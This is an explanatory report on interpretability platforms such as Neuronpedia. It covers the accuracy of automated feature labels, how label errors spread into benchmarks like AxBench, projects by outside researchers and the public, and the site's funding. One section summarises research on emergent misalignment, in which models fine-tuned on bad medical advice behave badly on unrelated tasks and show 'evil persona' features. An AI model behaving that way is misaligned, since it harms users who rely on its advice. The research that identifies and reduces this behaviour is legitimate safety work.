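*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this on a task where the model has to identify a word's first letter. For each letter, the researchers trained a simple classifier on only a few SAE features. If adding a second feature greatly improved the classifier, the SAE had probably split the letter between two features. For example, "L" showed a clear split, but "N" did not. The researchers then used the features the classifier picked to estimate how often other features had absorbed the first-letter information.

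"A is for Absorption" reports that a general feature can fail to fire on inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. This absorption occurred in Gemma Scope SAEs and in SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer features at once. A larger dictionary may therefore give a site more specific features while making its general features miss more of the inputs they should cover.

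First letters are convenient to study because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. Listing every sentence that contains, say, a threat is much harder, so similar gaps in a feature for threats would be harder to find. The first-letter results do not show how common such gaps are for complex concepts. When a concept has a clear list of examples, visitors can test the feature on all of them, as in the Scrabble-list test of the z-word feature.

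### Would a better labelling model help?

A better labelling model should help when a feature has one clear meaning and the evidence is good enough to show it. The "ends in 'u'" feature is a likely example, because language models often have trouble with spelling. A model that could write and run a short program on the active tokens might have found the pattern. The studies above don't show how much newer models have improved labels in general, because none compares old and new models on the same features with the same evidence.

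Agents can test and revise labels, but they have had mixed results. In *NeuronScope*, one agent writes a broad description of a neuron from the passages that activate it most, a second breaks this description into separate conditions, and a third groups the conditions by meaning. A final agent rewrites each group's description several times, using scores that measure how well each version predicts the neuron's activations.

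On average, the system found about two meanings per neuron in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and about five in Llama-3.1-8B. Rewriting the descriptions raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, with most of the gain coming within five rounds. The final average correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer, so the descriptions still missed much of the neurons' behaviour. The main comparison was between the system with and without rewriting, so the gain does not measure how much splitting the meanings helped.

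Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent tools similar to Neuronpedia's, which let it look at weaker activations, write counterexamples, steer the model and check its own scores. The agent corrected some clear mistakes. Delphi had labeled one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent found that it responded to words about television. However, the agent's average detection score was 81%, slightly below Delphi's 85%. It rarely used steering, which did not improve its scores, and it once tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain two percentage points.

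The researchers take this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how good a label can be. But their expert labels suggest that a more accurate label can get a lower score. If so, similar scores for the agent and Delphi do not show that their labels are equally accurate, or that neither set can be improved.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) has stronger evidence that the choice of component matters. It trained language models that keep only the strongest neuron activations, and had GPT-4o mini label 100 neurons. Using only these labels, GPT-4o mini could tell active passages from inactive ones 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and 66.7% when the ordinary model was made as wide as the sparse one. The labelling model was the same each time, so the improvement came from neurons that were easier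 to describe.

The remedy therefore depends on the error:

| Error | What could fix it |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow, although the feature has one meaning | A better labelling model, with weaker activations and counterexamples to test |
| Right about the input but wrong about the effect | Promoted tokens and steering results |
| One label for several unrelated meanings | Several labels, or a component with a clearer meaning |
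| Gaps caused by absorption | A different SAE, since a label can only list the exceptions |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so running it on 50 million features would cost roughly $20 million to $85 million. Most labels on a large site will probably remain first guesses for now.

Automatically generated labels can be a reasonable starting point for visitors who open a feature's page and check the label against the rest of it. But someone who searches the labels for features that promote words about time may never find feature 5635, because its label mentions only political events and milestones.

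## How does a wrong label spread into other work?

A visitor to a feature's page can check its label against the example texts, the promoted tokens and the test box. Someone who sees the label elsewhere usually has less evidence. The best-documented case is AxBench, a benchmark that took its list of concepts from Neuronpedia's labels.

### Five routes off the page

| Route | What the reader may no longer see | Does a later correction arrive? |
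|---|---|---|
| Search results | Features whose labels don't match the query | Yes, at the next search |
| Node names in attribution graphs | The evidence, until the reader clicks on the node | Probably for the site's own labels, but not for names that users typed |
| Bulk exports | Live tests and newer labels | Only if the researcher downloads the data again |
| Programming interface (API) | Anything the script discards | Only at the next request |
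| Papers | Everything the authors did not copy | No, although a link may lead to the new label |

In June 2025, Lin made the labels from a new method the default in attribution graphs for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B. One new label, "say 8", replaced a label about citation numbers. Visitors had already generated almost 5,000 graphs, and the correction probably reached those too, because the viewer takes its labels from the site. But if a visitor had put the feature in a supernode called "citation numbers", that name would still be in the saved link. This risk follows from how the site saves graphs, but there is no documented case of an outdated name misleading anyone.

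Scripts can also request labels through the API, which received a record 100,000 calls a day around the same time. According to Neuronpedia's page for its Python library, one call returns a feature's activations along with its explanations. A script that stores only the explanation discards the activations, which are the evidence for it. AI agents could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents for interpretability research and says they still fall short in places, but it does not report an agent spreading a wrong label.

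Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* recommends downloading a full export for larger jobs, to reduce the load on the site's servers. The exports include top activations as well as labels, so they preserve much of the evidence for the labels. But each download is a copy from one date, and people who run private versions of the site can import it and pass it on. Exports may also include explanations written by visitors, so a visitor's mistake can spread the same way.

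Papers sometimes cite a feature's label as evidence. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs often recover shallow patterns instead of meaning. One of its examples is a Gemma 2 2B feature labelled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". A footnote links to the feature's page but does not give the labelling method, the labelling model or the date.

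There is no evidence that this label is wrong, but readers cannot tell from a shallow label alone whether the feature is shallow or the labelling model missed something deeper. The paper's main argument does not depend on the label, because Bhalla and colleagues also trained classifiers on the features' activations to test how much meaning and grammar the features captured.

### How AxBench used the labels

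In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model towards it. They needed hundreds of concepts, so in November 2024 they scraped labels for four Gemma Scope SAEs from Neuronpedia, taking at most 16,000 from each. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written most of them. The benchmark uses 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The lack of a public list of labels for the SAEs of the larger Gemma 2 27B also limited their choice of model.

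Wu and colleagues used each label twice. They gave it to GPT-4o mini, which wrote training and test texts containing the concept. They also used the label to choose the SAE feature, which was the one the label belonged to.

A wrong label therefore hurt the SAE's score but not its competitors' scores. Suppose a feature predicts the number 8 but has the label "citation numbers". GPT-4o mini writes texts with citation numbers, and a method that learns from these texts can learn to detect them well. The SAE has to use its "8" feature, which detects them badly. The benchmark counts this as a failure of the SAE, even though the feature predicts the number 8 well.

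A correct label could also fail in the tests on Gemma 2 2B, because the SAEs were trained on the base model but the tests used the chat version, in which a feature may behave differently.

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), was relevant to the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

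steering score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent and relevant reply scores 0 if it does not contain the concept named in the label.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
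| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the feature that best detects the concept in the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

The two SAE rows show results for the same SAEs, with features chosen in different ways. For detection, choosing features by examples instead of labels closed 90% of the gap between the SAE and the best method. The SAEs usually contained a feature that detected the concept much better than the feature labeled with that concept.

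Some of this gain may have come from writing style. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a feature could score well by detecting GPT-4o mini's style. Using word counts alone gave a score of 0.914. The test data also included texts in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense, which limited this shortcut. Even so, 90% is best treated as an upper estimate of how much label choice explains.

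Choosing features by examples did not improve steering. Similarly, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several steering methods and tasks that the features that correlate best with a behaviour are not always the best for producing it. It also found that features pointing in a similar direction to a trained classifier steered about equally well, so a concept may be spread over several features that a single label search would not find together.

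Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that the SAEs' poor results were "at least partially a reflection of the limitations of auto-interpretability". The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", leaves out this qualification.

### Two replies to AxBench

Arad and colleagues kept AxBench's pairs of concepts and features but removed those whose features had little effect on the output. The table gives their steering scores for Gemma 2 9B:

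| Layer | SAE in AxBench | Their rerun, all features | Their rerun, best filter | Prompting in AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement appeared before any filtering. The rerun sampled new instructions and used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this part of the improvement is not evidence about feature choice. The fair comparison is between the two middle columns.

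The filter also drops concepts instead of finding better features for them. The remaining concepts may be easier to steer towards, but the scores for prompting and the other methods cover the full list of concepts. The filter is still practical for someone who can choose among many features. It takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or roughly 27 hours for an SAE with 16,384 features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball" to their questions. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

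With these features and tags, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several forums but remained below prompting. 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as the SAEs in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well when they used the same method with the Llama Scope SAEs.

They had changed both the labels and the features, so to help separate the two effects, they compared the features their method had selected with a random set, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features still steered better, even when the selection didn't use their effect on the output. Some of the improvement therefore came from better features rather than better labels.

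Easier targets may also explain part of the gain. Prompting improved too when the target was a simple tag, which suggests that "baseball" is easier to work into a reply than many of AxBench's concepts. But easier targets do not explain the whole gain, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. AxBench's choice of steering strengths is unlikely to explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept.

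The judge also made mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a feature tagged "training" and asked for a drawing of a house made of text characters, the model built it from the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge scored the reply 0 on whether it included the concept. With a feature tagged "spain" strengthened, the model wrote a code example with a comment in Spanish, which also scored 0. A benchmark average doesn't distinguish errors like these from wrong labels.

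### How much of the gap do labels explain?

Label choice may explain up to 90% of the gap in detection. Its effect on steering is harder to judge because neither reply changed only the labels while keeping AxBench's features the same.

In the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 49% of Neuronpedia's labels for similar Gemma 2 2B SAEs passed a lenient test of whether they described the feature's effect on the output. For a rough estimate, assume that the same share of AxBench's labels were right and that every wrong label scored 0. The right ones then averaged 0.165 / 0.49 ≈ 0.34. Fixing every label would raise the SAE's average to about that level, which closes only a quarter of the gap to prompting. For wrong labels to explain the whole gap, about 82% of the labels would have to be wrong, and the remaining features would have to steer as well as prompting.

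Arad and colleagues' results suggest a similar range. Their filter closed 32% of the gap between their unfiltered rerun and prompting at layer 20, and 12% at layer 31. These figures are approximate because they reflect both better features and the removal of difficult concepts, and because the prompting scores come from AxBench's judge. Faulty labels probably account for a substantial part of the SAEs' poor result in AxBench, but prompting would likely keep most of its advantage in steering even if the labels were correct.

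### The November 2025 label refresh

On 12 November 2025, Neuronpedia announced that it had updated many of its Gemma Scope labels with its general explainer. The update covers 26 SAEs with about 1.6 million features, though some labels may not have changed. It includes three of the four layers that AxBench used, leaving out only layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B.

The refresh could not change AxBench, because Wu and colleagues had already published the 500-concept sets, along with training and test data for all 16,000 concepts, and had trained new collections of directions on the larger set. All of this still uses the labels from November 2024. A benchmark needs fixed concepts so that later results can be compared with earlier ones, but any errors in those concepts carry over to each new study that uses them, such as Arad and colleagues' reply.

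Someone who now looks up an AxBench feature on Neuronpedia may find a label that does not match the concept in the benchmark. The same could happen with the feature that Bhalla and colleagues cite, which belongs to one of the refreshed SAEs. The refresh also complicates repeating Jørgensen and Hansen's random comparison, which used layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The refresh covered layer 32 but not layer 17, so the result for layer 32 could depend on when they fetched the labels.

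The refreshed labels may not be better than the old ones. Neuronpedia's announcement lists the models, layers and SAE sizes, but not the changed labels, and it doesn't compare the accuracy of the new and old labels. Rerunning AxBench on the same features, with new test texts written from the refreshed labels, would directly show how much the labels matter.

### Features that a label search misses

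A label search finds a feature only if the feature's label mentions the concept or something close to it. The results page can't show which relevant features the search missed, so a visitor may wrongly conclude that the model has no feature for the concept.

On its map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features, Google PAIR invites visitors to search the labels to see whether a feature "is present". An empty result could mean at least three things: the feature exists under another label, the SAE did not learn a feature for the concept, or the model does not represent the concept. The map also groups features under names written by a language model, so readers who rely on those names are one step further from the evidence.

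Searches for rare concepts can also return mostly wrong features, even if few labels are wrong. Suppose ten of the 16,384 features respond to threats, and five of those ten are labeled as threat features. If one in 1,000 of the other features is also given that label by mistake, a search for threats returns about 21 features. About 16 of them have nothing to do with threats, and the search misses five of the ten that do.

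AxBench's detection results suggest that such misses are common, since another feature usually did much better than the one whose label named the concept. Visitors can look for the better features by running several sentences that contain the concept through Neuronpedia's search via inference, which doesn't use labels. Comparing the results with those for similar sentences without the concept helps rule out features that respond to something else. This method can't find a feature that the SAE never learned.

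### Safeguards, and how to check a feature before citing it

On Neuronpedia, a feature can have more than one label, each listed with its method and model. Visitors can request scores, add and vote on explanations, and test features on new text. But anyone who copies a label into a spreadsheet or paper loses these safeguards unless they copy the details too.

Two labels for the same feature can agree and both be wrong, because labels often come from the same evidence. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, treats Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check rather than as the truth. But its own labels and Neuronpedia's both come from the passages that activate each feature most strongly, so both could miss the same weaker activations. Testing the feature on new text is a more independent check. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* calls such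 tests crucial and gives the example of a feature that seems to concern *Star Wars*, which a visitor can test with a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine.

One steering run is not enough to support a claim about a feature's effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a Qwen feature whose top passages suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. At a strength of 500, it instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers were gone. Steering a related Gemma feature produced a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to speaking as "we". A test at a single strength could easily have missed both switches. The researchers also screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features and found no other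 coherent switch. They do not conclude that switches are rare, because Qwen's text has already started to break down at the strengths that change its style.

Anyone who wants to cite a feature can use this short procedure:

1. Record the model, source and feature number, for example gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232. Add the exact label, the labelling method and model, and the date.
2. Compare the label with weak as well as strong activations, the promoted tokens and any other labels. Note the size of the text sample.
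3. Write at least five sentences that should activate the feature and five similar ones that should not. Run them in the test box and report both sets of results.
4. Run the first set through search via inference to see whether another feature fits the concept better.
5. If the claim is about the model's output, steer at several strengths in both directions, and compare the results with a random vector of the same length.
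6. Save the feature's data with the paper, so that readers can see the original evidence if the page changes.

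## What have independent researchers and non-specialists done with these platforms?

Anyone with a browser can follow that procedure, but the outside projects with the best evidence so far have come from people who already knew how to run a controlled experiment. Engineers new to the field have mostly built tools and repeated other people's studies. A careful trial with members of the public used its own software instead of a hosted platform.

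### What the usage figures show

In June 2025, Lin reported that visitors had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs since the tool opened in May, and that API traffic had reached a record 100,000 calls a day. Figures on Neuronpedia's home page in late 2026, such as 50 million searchable features and other directions, measure the site's content rather than its use. The 1.3 million "community explanations" announced in November 2026 are also a poor guide to participation, because one automated run can describe hundreds of thousands of neurons, as Transluce's did. Players of the 2023 game wrote about 10,000 explanations by hand.

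The number of users is hard to estimate from API calls. A script that fetched every feature of six SAEs, each with 16,384 features, would make about 98,000 calls, so a single user could account for nearly the whole record. Some users probably do work this way, because in May 2026 Lin and Chanin asked people not to "hammer the API" for individual features. The graph count also doesn't distinguish a visitor who tried one prompt from a researcher who made dozens of graphs for a study. Both counts exclude people who work from exports or a private copy of the site.

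### Trained researchers outside the large laboratories

Giuseppe Birardi, of the Italian company Orma Lab, set out to automate the slowest part of reading an attribution graph, grouping its features into supernodes. An experienced reader reportedly needs about two hours per graph. Birardi first described the method in the single-author *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, and Neuronpedia featured it in November 2025. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) is a fuller version, with a co-author from EleutherAI and much stricter tests. The machine learning conference ICML lists it as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

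The method groups and names features by how they activate, without using written labels. Neuronpedia's API supplies the graph, and a language model writes four or five short "probe" prompts about the same concepts. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, one feature is weakly active on the last word, "is", which isn't enough to show what the feature represents. On the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as" when they lead up to the word "capital", and its strength rises from 3.6 to about 63, so the program names it "Say (capital)". Fixed thresholds determine each grouping, so a reader can check why a feature was placed in its group.

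For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo compared their groups with the human-made ones on Neuronpedia:

| Grouping | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The automatic method's higher scores are weak evidence in its favor, because it kept 22 times as many features and anything left out counts as error in both scores.

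In a second, more informative test, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features grouped under one state, strengthened those grouped under another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With Texas as the target, the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 starting states and the human groups for 38. Random features from the same layers never worked, and the graph's most influential features worked for at most six. The program did about as well as a person on the one graph where a comparison was possible.

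They then tried all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, along with three other subjects:

| Subject | Successful swaps | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books, given a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies, given a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters, given a painting | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These rates use the best result for each pair from seven combinations of groups, with a search for a better strength when the first failed, so a visitor who tries a single setting will probably succeed less often. The random features had the same advantages, so the contrast is still good evidence that the groups capture the concepts they are named after. This evidence covers only simple factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, and the result for paintings shows that success on capitals doesn't carry over to every subject.

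A simpler method is to give the feature descriptions to a language model and ask it to form the groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that this method found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. But a wrong description could put a feature in the wrong group.

Michael Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences and machine learning, borrowed a method from biology. Kenney, in *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, took 99 graphs from Neuronpedia and counted every pattern of connections among three nodes. The program compared each count with counts from 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the same graph:

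Z = (count in the real graph − average count in the rewired graphs) / standard deviation across the rewired graphs

The feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B, stood out. It was more common than expected in all 99 graphs, with an average Z-score of 25.7. Anthropic's researchers had already pointed out such a loop in the Dallas circuit, and Kenney's count suggests that it is typical. The pattern was also similar across types of task, so it may reflect how attribution graphs are built more than how a model does arithmetic or writes code.

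Kenney's description of the comparison conflicts with the results, however. According to Kenney, connections in the rewired graphs still ran only from earlier to later layers. That would make loops that return to their starting point impossible in both the real and rewired graphs, yet Kenney reports significantly fewer such loops in 98% of the real graphs. The rewired graphs must therefore have contained some backward connections, and part of the excess of feedforward loops may exist only because real attribution graphs have none. Rerunning the analysis with strictly forward rewiring would settle this. The copy on the forum LessWrong was automatically rejected under a rule against writing that relies on language models, so the rejection is not a review of the analysis.

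Arditi and Chen had more support than either of these researchers. They worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with a mentor from the company, and trained their own SAEs. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI had found features behind this effect in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*), and Arditi and Chen looked for similar ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

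They trained each model on bad medical advice, measured how its average activations changed, and listed the 200 SAE features whose directions best matched the change. One Llama feature on the list responds to prompts asking the model to play an evil character. Switching off ten selected features in one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, and the text stayed coherent. To the researchers' surprise, the selected features in Llama also became stronger after training on good data, so a rise in these features is not enough to identify a misaligned model.

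Neuronpedia played no part in that result. It put the SAEs online four months later, in September 2025, with feature pages for seven layers of each model and live steering for Llama. Readers can now test the "evil persona" feature for themselves.

### Engineers entering the field

While still learning interpretability through the ARENA training course, Zach Goldfine built a program that helps an AI coding agent replicate published papers on open models. He used it to make a draft replication of Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, testing six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The program can run on a MacBook. Lin and colleagues publicised it and planned to list its results on Neuronpedia, but Neuronpedia didn't supply the computing power.

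Others replicated the same study with their own code. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, by the search-marketing firm Dejan AI, used a compressed 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on one consumer graphics card. *I used this repo to partially replicate Anthropic's emotion* found that Llama 3.3 70B mostly resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, when Llama was about to answer, its emotion representations tended to follow the user's emotion, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.11 in Claude. This difference shows which part of the original finding may not be general.

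Andy Xu trained a natural language autoencoder for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and visitors can try it on the site. Neuronpedia found it "surprisingly workable" on simple concepts but couldn't reproduce the more complex result of the model planning a rhyme in advance. This is an informal impression, without a score for how often the descriptions are right. InterpKit, a tool by Davide Zani, another newcomer, lets users run a steering experiment with one typed command.

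These projects show that engineers can get started quickly, but there is little evidence yet that their findings hold up. The evidence from teaching is similarly limited. Bau (2026) asked a class at Northeastern University to set up access to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs models remotely, and reproduce experiments with the logit lens. *Persona Explorer* (Demir, 2026) describes a five-week BlueDot project that built a separate interface for browsing features linked to different personas. Neither compared what students learned with and without hosted tools.

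### Members of the public

In October 2026 Neuronpedia announced the Drift Calibrator, a research interface from MIT Media Lab. It probably grew out of a trial in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which tested whether ordinary people could use a model's activations to follow changes in its behaviour.

The 246 participants each had two ten-minute chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first, nobody saw any activations. In the second, 85 people saw a fixed chart of six traits, such as sycophancy and empathy, 80 saw a chart that changed after every message, and 81 saw no chart. The score for each trait was:

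s = (a · v) / |v|²

Here a is the activation on the last token of the user's message, and v is the average difference between the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite. After the chat, participants rated the model on each trait, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the average scores.

People who saw either chart predicted the model more accurately than people who saw none, a modest gain of 0.36 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a chart would be more accurate than a random person without one about 60% of the time. The changing chart did better than the fixed one by a similar margin. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model, although their ratings did not become more accurate.

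The main weakness is that the correct answers came from the same scores that the chart displayed. One participant asked for advice on making friends, ignored the chart, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy because its replies seemed kind. The empathy score was negative throughout, so the study counted this rating as a large error, though it may have been correct. Karny and colleagues had checked that the scores rose when they told the model to show more of a trait, but this doesn't establish that the scores are more accurate than a person's judgment of a particular conversation. The trial is good evidence that non-specialists can learn to read such a display, but weaker evidence that it helps them judge a chatbot.

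There is less evidence about journalists' use of these platforms. Neuronpedia's home page shows the names of *MIT Technology Review* and *VentureBeat*, but this doesn't show whether their reporters used its tools.

### What the work would need without hosting

Hosting made much more difference to some of these projects than to others:

| Project | What Neuronpedia supplied | What it would have taken otherwise |
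|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo's grouping | Graphs, a viewer and the human-made groups | The free circuit-tracer library, a GPU, and someone to group a graph by hand |
| Kenney's motif count | 99 graphs in one format | Generating the graphs for open models, with no way to make new ones for Claude |
| Arditi and Chen's features | Pages and steering after the research | The same research, but readers would have to load the SAEs themselves |
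| Goldfine's replication program | Publicity and a planned listing | The same program and computer |
| Xu's autoencoder | A page where visitors can try it | The same training, but visitors would need to run the model |
| Karny and colleagues' trial | Nothing evident during the trial | The same trial |

Free downloads also made much of this work possible. Anyone who wants to make attribution graphs from scratch must first train transcoders, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* did for GPT-2 Small. For larger models, that training can take hundreds of GPU hours. But researchers can download trained transcoders and run Hanna and colleagues' library on their own machines. Hosting then saves them the setup, the hardware, and the work of making pages for the features.

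The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an outside developer's tool, uses Jacobian lenses that Neuronpedia has already fitted, because fitting a new one takes too long to do while a visitor waits. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a plan to fit a set of lenses for a research team and a hope of seeing some on Neuronpedia, which already had them. Researchers studying small models can work without Neuronpedia. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an independent test that found the lens failed on that model, ran on an ordinary processor with the tester's own version of the code. Writing that version took extra checking, including a comparison of its calculated gradients with the effects of small changes to the real network.

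### Limits on what outsiders can study

Hosted tools need public weights, so they can't cover the leading closed models, and they cover only some layers of many open ones. In November 2025, Neuronpedia offered SAE features for one of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers and three layers of Gemma 2 27B. Several SAEs added in 2026 cover a single middle layer. The choice of layers can determine what a search finds. Arditi and Chen found that the features with the largest effect on misalignment were concentrated in layers 7 to 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Someone with access to only a later layer might have found little and wrongly concluded that the model had no such features.

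Request limits matter mostly for experiments. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions, which would have taken nearly eight days at Neuronpedia's normal limit of 240 steering requests an hour, assuming one request per intervention. For natural language autoencoders, the default limit is 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each. A researcher could therefore describe at most 1,920 tokens an hour, which covers only a few short conversations in full. Neuronpedia raises its limits for free for researchers who ask by email, which helps people with a defined project more than people who are still exploring.

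A convenient display can also make a guess look like a finding. In a graph of a model refusing to help make a bomb, Kenney describes the feedforward loops as checking that "make" and "bomb" appear together before the model refuses. The shape of the loop alone can't establish this, and Kenney says it is an open question whether such loops act as filters. Suppressing each branch in turn would test it. Newcomers are probably most at risk of this mistake, because it is easy to find a clear pattern in a few examples even for random directions, as the BERT study showed.

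### What is left for a shared site to do

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that AI models had made small interpretability projects cheap, often costing "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". A website that only saves people from writing code becomes less valuable if an AI agent can write a steering script or a graph viewer in an afternoon. But the agent still needs a model to run, trained features to study and earlier results to compare with, and a shared site can provide these once for everyone, in a consistent format.

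Lin and colleagues were more concerned that people couldn't find all this new work. They opened Interpretability Explorer, a public map of tools, papers and replications, and anyone can contribute to it. It should reduce duplicated effort, but readers can't tell from a longer list which results to believe. Checking a project now often takes more skilled human time than producing it, and a polished write-up is a poor sign of quality when a language model can produce one. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) argues for rerunning interpretability studies as well as reading them, because rerunning exposes errors that reading alone misses.

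Goldfine's program was an early attempt at this, with standard result tables and a separate review of each replication. Neuronpedia also asks its contributors to use their own judgement. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin invited people to work on problems such as a reliable benchmark for natural language autoencoders, but asked them to use AI as a "copilot, not the director" and not to paste back its results without examining them.

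## Who pays for the platforms, and who decides what they host?

Neuronpedia is free to use, and charitable funds and AI companies support it. According to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site carries no advertising and there are no plans to make money from it. A few people decide what it hosts, and they have published very few rules for these decisions.

### Grants since 2023

Neuronpedia and its funders have described ten grants or supporters, but their announcements give amounts for only three.

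| Source | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin Chen, through Manifund | July 2023 | $2,500 | Work already done on the game |
| "EV", probably Effective Ventures | 2023 | $25,000 | The game |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Early 2024 | Not given | One year of work |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | After February 2024 | Not given | Not given |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2024 | $133,000 | General support |
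| AISTOF | By March 2025 | Not given | Not given |
| Neel Nanda and possibly others, through Manifund | After Gemma Scope's release in 2024 | Not given | 40 million feature pages, with labels |
| Neel Nanda, through Manifund | After Curt Tigges left | Not given | David Chanin's work |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | By late 2026 | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic | By late 2026 | Not given | Not given |

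Manifund is a website where donors fund projects directly or give a budget to "regrantors", who choose projects for them. Lin's first funding page there is now titled *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. On it, Chen explains that he made the $2,500 grant retroactively because Lin had built a working site before asking for money. He guessed the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates, but he was unsure whether it would help AI safety. Two years later he called the grant one of his "most prescient".

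The $25,000 grant is harder to trace. Another regrantor congratulated Lin on a grant from "EV", and Lin replied that it reduced his request by $25,000. "EV" probably means Effective Ventures, though it could also mean Emergent Ventures, a different grant programme. Lin was living on a three-month grant from an effective altruism fund at the time, and Effective Ventures was then the legal home of several such funds. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues note in *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024). It is unclear which fund made the decision. Joseph Bloom also received $25,000 in July 2023, but Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* lists that as a separate grant for his own research.

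Lin's grants ran out on 9 February 2024, and he began paying for the site himself. He had just applied for funding from OpenAI and the Long-Term Future Fund. By the time *Announcing Neuronpedia* introduced the site as a research service that spring, the Long-Term Future Fund had agreed to pay for a year, so the gap in funding was probably short.

While looking for money, Lin published a budget of $250,000 a year:

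| Item | Lin's estimate | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year | $90,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000 to $7,000 a month | $60,000 to $84,000 |
| Servers and databases | $3,000 to $5,000 a month | $36,000 to $60,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month | $36,000 |

Supporting one person, including taxes, would have taken 60% to 70% of the money. Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design and support. He said he would prefer $500,000, which would let him hand some of this work to contractors. The server estimate was low because the site then ran only GPT-2 Small, on ordinary processors. Neuronpedia now runs models as large as Llama 3.3 70B, which need expensive GPUs, so computing probably takes a much larger share today.

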